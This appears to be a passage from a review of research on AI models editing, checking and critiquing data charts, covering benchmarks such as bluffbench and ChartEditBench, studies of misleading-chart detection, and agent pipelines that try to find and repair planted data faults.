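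Tang and colleagues trained five small open models on about 90,000 examples of edits and tested them on four outside benchmarks, which gave 20 comparisons with the untrained versions. Training raised the share of requirements met in 19 of the 20 comparisons but reduced unrequested changes in only 10. The model that altered the second value was a trained one, and its untrained version had edited the chart exactly as requested.

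The gap between meeting the requirements and making exact edits is widest for long instructions. On the benchmark with the most demanding requests, the strongest of the five models met 89.6 percent of the requirements after training, but only 9 percent of its edits were exact. It made about three unrequested changes for every four tasks. These include changes to titles and colours as well as data, so we can't tell from this rate how often the model altered the data. Larger models may make fewer unrequested changes.

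Errors can also build up over successive edits, as in a loop with several rounds. In *ChartEditBench* (Kapadnis, Baghel and colleagues, 2026), models made five changes to a chart, each starting from the model's own previous code. Scores fell from the earlier changes to the later ones, partly because the later changes were harder by design. Edits to the data crashed more often than edits to the style.

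One way to protect the rest of a chart during revision is to let the model change only the lines of code that seem wrong. In *Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compare a chart with the original it should reproduce and mark those lines. The main model then writes a patch for them, and software merges it into the script. On ChartMimic, this raised GPT-4o's low-level score from 81.6 to 87.6, while choosing the best of several fresh attempts reached 82.7. The share of scripts that ran rose only from 92.4 to 93.3 percent, so most of the gain probably came from charts that had already rendered. The small model needs the original chart to mark the lines.

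### What makes feedback usable

The most detailed evidence on the feedback itself comes from diagrams. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) gave two models 100 requests to change existing drawings written in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in scientific documents. They ran each request three times for every pairing of a model with a checker and allowed up to five rounds of checking and revision. Eight people rated the results from 1 to 5, so this study, unlike Yang's, does not depend on a judge model. The drawings contain no data, so they can be compared with charts only on faults of form.

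Models checking their own edits accepted too many flawed ones. Gemini 3 Flash recognised about 95 percent of its perfect edits, but nearly three in ten of the edits it accepted were flawed. For Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller model, the share was about seven in ten. The loop stops when the checker accepts an edit, so each false acceptance ends the repair too early.

How much feedback helped depended on the model receiving it. Qwen got only 20 to 24 of the 100 edits perfect at first, and feedback from Gemini raised that by up to 17. Gemini started at around 75, and its own feedback on the picture added two. Reux and colleagues also tried a checker that always replied that the change was missing and should be applied. This helped Qwen about as much as Qwen's own feedback did, but it made Gemini's results worse, because most of Gemini's drawings were already right and the message led it to alter them.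 Needless criticism did similar harm in the histogram task.

Researchers studied 138 rounds of feedback and how the models responded to it. Some of the feedback was wrong because the checker had misread the drawing or misunderstood the request, and some was correct but useless. When a revision produced a perfect drawing, the feedback had usually pinpointed the fault, included a way to fix it, covered everything that needed fixing, and kept to the original request.

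Suppose a user asks a model to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark, and it removes the fins instead. "The shark looks wrong" is true but doesn't tell the model what to change. A useful checker would point out that the teeth are still there and the fins are missing, and tell the model to delete the shapes that form the teeth and restore the fins. A checker that forgets the request might criticize the shark's outline, much as the chart critic criticized the sunburst's styling.

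For feedback to help, the model must also be able to act on it. Qwen often ignored correct advice, or reformatted the code and added comments without changing the chart.

The best results came from a checker that gave no advice. It scored each drawing by its similarity to versions that people had already rated perfect, and stopped the loop once the match was close enough. With this checker, Gemini reached 85 perfect edits. Stopping at the right time helped the stronger model more than any criticism did, but the checker needed examples of the right answer, which don't exist for a new request about data.

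## Whether models notice that a chart or its data is wrong

A visual feedback loop can repair only the faults its critic notices. ChatGPT pointed out no problem in any of the 42 poor charts it drew for the novices at Davis, and in three of the failures Yang examined, the critic accepted a plausible chart with the wrong structure. These results don't show whether the models missed the faults or saw them and ignored them. Two tests from Posit, a data analysis software company, suggest different answers.

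### A car data set with the trend reversed

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) begins with mtcars, a table of car models that comes with the programming language R. In the real table, fuel economy falls as horsepower rises. Couch and Altman secretly replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus the car's own. If the highest value were 300, a car with 250 would now have 50. This reverses the order of the cars by horsepower, so fuel economy now rises with horsepower. They then asked a model to plot fuel economy against horsepower, showed it the result and asked for a description.

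Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that fuel economy falls as horsepower rises, which contradicted the chart. The plotting code was correct and the chart matched the altered table.

The test, called bluffbench, had 11 cases of this kind, built on data sets that are common online, such as tables of cars, diamonds and irises. Another 13 cases used invented data with names that suggest a relationship that isn't in the data. One lists the weekly study hours and exam scores of 75 students. Studying more makes almost no difference overall, but the students who studied for 20 to 25 hours scored far higher than everyone else. In the published excerpts, all three models mentioned that group, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that more study time went with slightly better scores on average.

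Each model tried every case three times. Posit later summarised these November 2025 results as single-digit scores on the reversed data sets and 50 to 65 percent on the invented ones. A chart in the same summary shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12 percent on the reversed sets, but the discrepancy is small because, with 33 tries per model, 12 percent is four correct answers and 9 percent is three.

Couch and Altman care more about the invented cases because people seldom secretly tamper with an analyst's data. The higher scores on those cases did not reassure them, since a typical data scientist would have a much better than 50% chance of spotting the odd group of students.

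### Evidence that eyesight was not the cause

Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never reported the reversed trend in a doctored table of diamonds, where larger stones cost less. The same models could usually read scatterplots that gave them nothing to expect, so the failure was not simply an inability to read scatterplots. On data sets named "df" with columns named "x" and "y", GPT-5.2 described all of the rising, falling and curved patterns correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 described 92 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. When the models received only the picture and did not write the code, they scored 97, 100 and 87 percent, respectively.

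Couch and Altman (2026), in *Agents for correct, transparent, and reproducible data analysis*, give one example from a talk, in which an agent correctly reported three cyan points in a plot. They also cite Vo and colleagues, who found that models count a dog's legs correctly when the picture shows four but not when it shows five.

One of several attempted remedies was a prompt that told the model to write itself a memo about the visual elements alone, ignoring the axis labels, before interpreting the plot. This raised the score on the invented data to 92 percent but didn't help with the reversed data sets. Extra reasoning before the answer didn't help with those either.

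Altman and Couch also tried a remedy that resembles a visual feedback loop. A second copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, described the plot, and the first copy received that description before answering the user. The descriptions were mostly right. For the diamonds, the second copy reported that price fell as size increased, but the first copy still told the user that price rose. Altman and Couch then put the correct description at the start of the first copy's own answer, and the first copy mostly ignored that too.

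The second copy did well partly because it was told to ignore the labels. Altman and Couch did not want to give that instruction to a data-analysis agent, which needs the labels to make sense of the data. A critic needs them too, because it can't tell whether a line shows film budgets or film takings without reading the axis. But the words on the axis also lead a model to expect a particular trend.

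### From 9 to 73 percent

Newer models solved most of the problem without any of these remedies. This table lists the models that set a new record on the reversed data sets, according to Posit's June 2026 summary.

| Model | Released | Score on reversed data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
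| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

Claude Fable 5's score of 73 percent probably understates its ability, because almost all of its failures came on cases that triggered a biology safety filter, which passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Posit still called the score below human level, since any data scientist would get close to 100 percent, but expected models to reach near-perfect scores soon.

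The conversations in bluffbench are simple. The model has one tool, gets a clear request in the first message and interprets the plot straight away, whereas a real agent might draw one hundreds of messages into a session. Posit also warned that newer models may have seen the test in their training data or may recognise it as a test. But when its staff later tried the same trick in longer, messier sessions, the models still weren't fooled, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the gains.

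Posit also found that the Claude models it tried, except Claude Haiku 4.5, did better on the invented data when they ran inside its own product, Posit Assistant, than in the bare test. Posit credits some combination of factors in the product's prompts but hasn't identified which ones made the difference.

### Imputed values and stuck sensors

In July 2026, Posit released a harder successor, bluffbench2, which doesn't rely on a trick. The model is an agent that can run R code in the user's session. It first draws a few plots and tables unrelated to the test. The user's messages are short, and the software surrounds them with automatic reminders like those real coding agents receive. Then the user asks for a plot that contains a subtle artefact, a pattern caused by how the data were recorded or processed.

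In one example, most patients' cholesterol values scatter normally, but a few lie exactly on a straight line because someone filled in one study site's missing values with estimates from a formula. Other cases involve a sensor stuck on one reading, a faulty join between two tables, swapped columns, mixed units, or repeated measurements treated as independent.

A model gets a full point for mentioning the artefact when it presents the plot, and half a point if it does so only after the user asks what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the best score, 16 percent. Since every artefact a model mentions earns at least half a point, these two mentioned at most 32 percent of the artefacts and missed at least 68 percent, even after the user asked what they saw.

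This time Posit attributes the failure to the models' vision. In an earlier version of one scatterplot, the suspicious points formed a slightly denser cluster, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently mentioned them. Models generally mentioned artefacts when they were a little more obvious, so they seem to miss the subtler faults rather than see them and leave them out.

That argument fits the evidence, but it doesn't fully settle whether the models see poorly or just don't look closely. A person who glances at a plot also notices a dense cluster and misses five points on a line. Showing the models the same plots and asking about the exact region with the artefact would help distinguish these explanations. Posit also says an attentive analyst would excel on this test, but gives no scores for people.

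The models sometimes added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and these runs were much less likely to mention the artefact. In the cholesterol plot, a fitted line could run straight through the imputed points and make them look normal. A feedback loop might encourage models to add such lines, since Claude 3.7 added a red trend line to a milk chart in the Statistics Netherlands study.

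For models released since then, the nearest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026), a test of questions about scientific images in which models can run code and inspect the image. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64 percent, answering 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three attempts. More inspection didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent, compared with 59 percent. These questions direct the model to something in the picture, so noticing an unexpected fault is probably harder.

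### Charts that mislead by design

Posit tested whether models notice faults in a chart's data, and other researchers have tested whether they notice faults in how a chart presents its data.

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, first tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash could read ordinary charts. They rewrote a standard test of 53 multiple-choice questions with new charts so that the models couldn't rely on memory. All three models did better overall than the general public had done on the original test. But two of them did much worse than people at reading a single value off a scatterplot, a skill that matters for a critic checking plotted numbers. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 33 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 7 percent, compared with 85 percent for people and 25 percent for guessing.

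Seto and colleagues then showed the models 2,855 misleading charts, each with one labelled fault, and 285 corrected versions. The prompt listed the possible faults with their definitions and asked the model to name every one that applied, or none. They scored each answer with the Jaccard index,

J = (number of faults in both lists) / (number of faults in either list),

where one list is the model's and the other is the answer key. If a chart's only fault is a missing legend and the model names that and a cramped size, J is 1/2. If the model names only the size, J is 0.

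All three models had median scores at or near zero on area, bar and line charts with "inappropriate aggregation", the category closest to the problem of totals and means in the film example. A median of zero means that the model did not name the fault on at least half of those charts, even though the prompt named and defined it. The models also did badly on line charts that showed only a selected part of the data. Overall, they did better on visible faults, such as missing legends and overcrowded points.

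Poor detection came with many false alarms. The rates in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct on ordinary charts | False faults per misleading chart | False faults per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1% | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 1.82 | 2.19 |

Claude was the best at naming the misleading elements and raised the fewest false alarms, but it came last on ordinary charts. Its low score there is partly due to the scoring software, which often marked its long explanations wrong even when the answer was right.

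All three models named about as many false faults on corrected charts as on misleading ones. A critic like Gemini 3 Flash would ask for about two needless repairs per corrected chart, and over-editing often starts with such requests. Some of these complaints were probably fair, since the most common one, that the chart was too small, is a matter of taste, and a chart may still have other faults after the planted one is removed.

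Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, found that models had similar difficulty telling sound charts from misleading ones in social media posts. They gave 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 with charts, half of them misleading, to 16 models, including GPT-5.4. The models had a basic ability to find misleading elements, which depended on the wording of the prompt. Their explanations of why a chart might mislead were so similar in meaning for sound and misleading charts that a map of them formed a single dense cloud.

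### Reading the values back out of the picture

A model can also fall for a misleading chart without anyone asking it to look for faults. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, built 800 pairs of charts to measure this. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a single misleading feature, such as a vertical axis that runs upside down. The model answers the same question about both charts on a seven-point scale, for instance from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". Software computes the correct answer G from the data. If O is the model's answer for the sound chart and M its answer for the misleading one, the Deception Score is the average of

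|M − G| − |O − G|.

Suppose the correct answer is 3, and the model answers 4 for the sound chart and 6 for the misleading one. The errors are 1 and 3, so the misleading feature added 2. The score subtracts the first error because the model would have made it even without the misleading feature.

GPT-4o's average score across all the pairs was 0.50, compared with 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Upside-down axes increased error the most, by 1.97 points for GPT-4o and 2.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

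Mahbub and colleagues then had each model first write out the chart's structure, including its data values and the direction and range of its axes, and answer the question using both the picture and this description. Eight of the ten models improved, with GPT-4o's score falling to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.02. Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. In one example its description correctly recorded an upside-down axis, but its answer still followed how the line looked, much as the answers of the models Posit tested went against the correct description of the diamonds.

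This step could make a critic more careful, but it recovers only what is in the chart. Mahbub and colleagues kept the data the same within each pair, so none of their eight kinds of deception involves a wrong sum or a missing row. The film chart plots takings under the title "Film budgets by year", so even a perfect description of it would list the takings, 320 and 300, as budgets.

Seto and colleagues left out two faults, missing data and concealed uncertainty, because charts with these faults didn't look misleading without the accompanying questions. They suggest that models could find mismatches by comparing charts with the underlying data, but did not test this.

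### Emergency calls with five planted faults

Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, planted five faults by hand in a dataset of 100 emergency 911 calls with nine columns. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both the data file and a picture of the resulting chart, and asked them to find the problem and repair it. If a model failed, the researcher gave hints for up to 15 minutes, first about where to look and then about how to make the repair.

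In one setup, a single model did everything in an ordinary chat. In the other, five agents running on the same model split the work. A detector looked for faults, a reviewer checked whether the evidence supported them, a planner specified each repair, a fixer changed a copy of the file, and a quality reviewer compared the copy with the original.

| Planted fault | Single agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
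| A value missing from a column that otherwise always holds 1 | All four found it; none repaired it | GPT-4o and GPT-4 repaired it |
| A time in the description that differs by an hour from the time column | GPT-5 repaired it; GPT-4 did with a hint | GPT-5 repaired it |
| The same coordinates attached to different places | GPT-5 found it; none repaired it | GPT-5 found it; none repaired it |
| A ZIP code changed to "19044-A" | GPT-5 found it; the others needed a hint; none repaired it | GPT-4o repaired it with a hint |
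| A stray comma that pushes values into the wrong columns | None repaired it | None repaired it |

The models were best at finding faults visible within a single column. Conflicts between columns were harder to find because a model had to link the time in the written description to the time given for the same event in a separate column. Only GPT-5 did this unaided.

The models repaired far fewer faults than they detected. According to the paper's findings, the single agents completed 2 of 20 repairs (four models times five faults) and the five-agent system completed 4 of 20. The abstract says that models repaired single-field faults under both set-ups, but the findings report that no single agent repaired the missing value. The three GPT models worked out that it should be 1 but did not produce the corrected file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Unknown" in its place.

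Dividing the work didn't reliably help. The extra repairs were to the missing value and the ZIP code, but GPT-4 no longer found the time conflict, which it had repaired with a hint when working alone. The missing-value repair was also lucky. According to the log, the system filled the gap with the column's median, which is right only because every other value is 1. In a column of ages, the same method would insert a plausible but invented age.

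Dividing the work did make failures easier to locate. In the ZIP code case, the fixer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the whole row, and the quality reviewer caught the deletion. Many other attempts ended earlier, when the detector found nothing to pass on.

The study by Kashireddy and colleagues is exploratory. They planted one example of each fault, the first author ran the experiments, and they describe what they observed instead of estimating success rates. Two of the four models were also old by August 2026, when the study appeared, and newer ones might find more of the planted faults. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports results on an exam the charting company wrote. No model earned an A before July 2026, but by November four passed all 43 items, though an exam with set questions makes it clear what to check.

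### What a critic gains from the data

Kashireddy and colleagues always supplied the chart and the data together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. We can partly answer this by working out how the faults would affect a chart.

Suppose the chart shows calls per ZIP code. The value "19044-A" gets its own bar with a single call, and a critic could spot the odd label in the picture. If the model then deletes the row, the chart looks better but shows 99 calls instead of 100. A critic comparing the two pictures would probably approve. Comparing the data files would reveal the deletion, because one has fewer rows.

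If the chart shows calls per hour, moving one call from 15:39 to 16:39 makes one bar slightly shorter and the next slightly taller, and nothing in the picture looks wrong. A model that has the file can find the conflict by comparing the two records of the call's time.

A model with the file open may still not make these comparisons. The agents in bluffbench2 could run any R command on the data and still missed most of the artefacts. A few lines of code would have shown that some cholesterol values lay exactly on a line, but the model needed a reason to run them. In the 911 study, hints sometimes provided that reason. GPT-4 compared the two times only after the researcher told it that both described the same event, and it could then repair the conflict. Some checks don't depend on the model suspecting a problem, because ordinary software can count rows, recompute totals and list values that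 don't fit their column after every revision.

Other questions can't be answered from the file alone. "19044-A" is malformed, but the correct code may not be 19044. Removing duplicate rows would have been right in the VisEval case where GPT-4 counted a lecturer twice. But two identical rows in a table of emergency calls might be a copying mistake or two calls about the same accident, and only someone who knows how the dispatch centre records its calls can say which.
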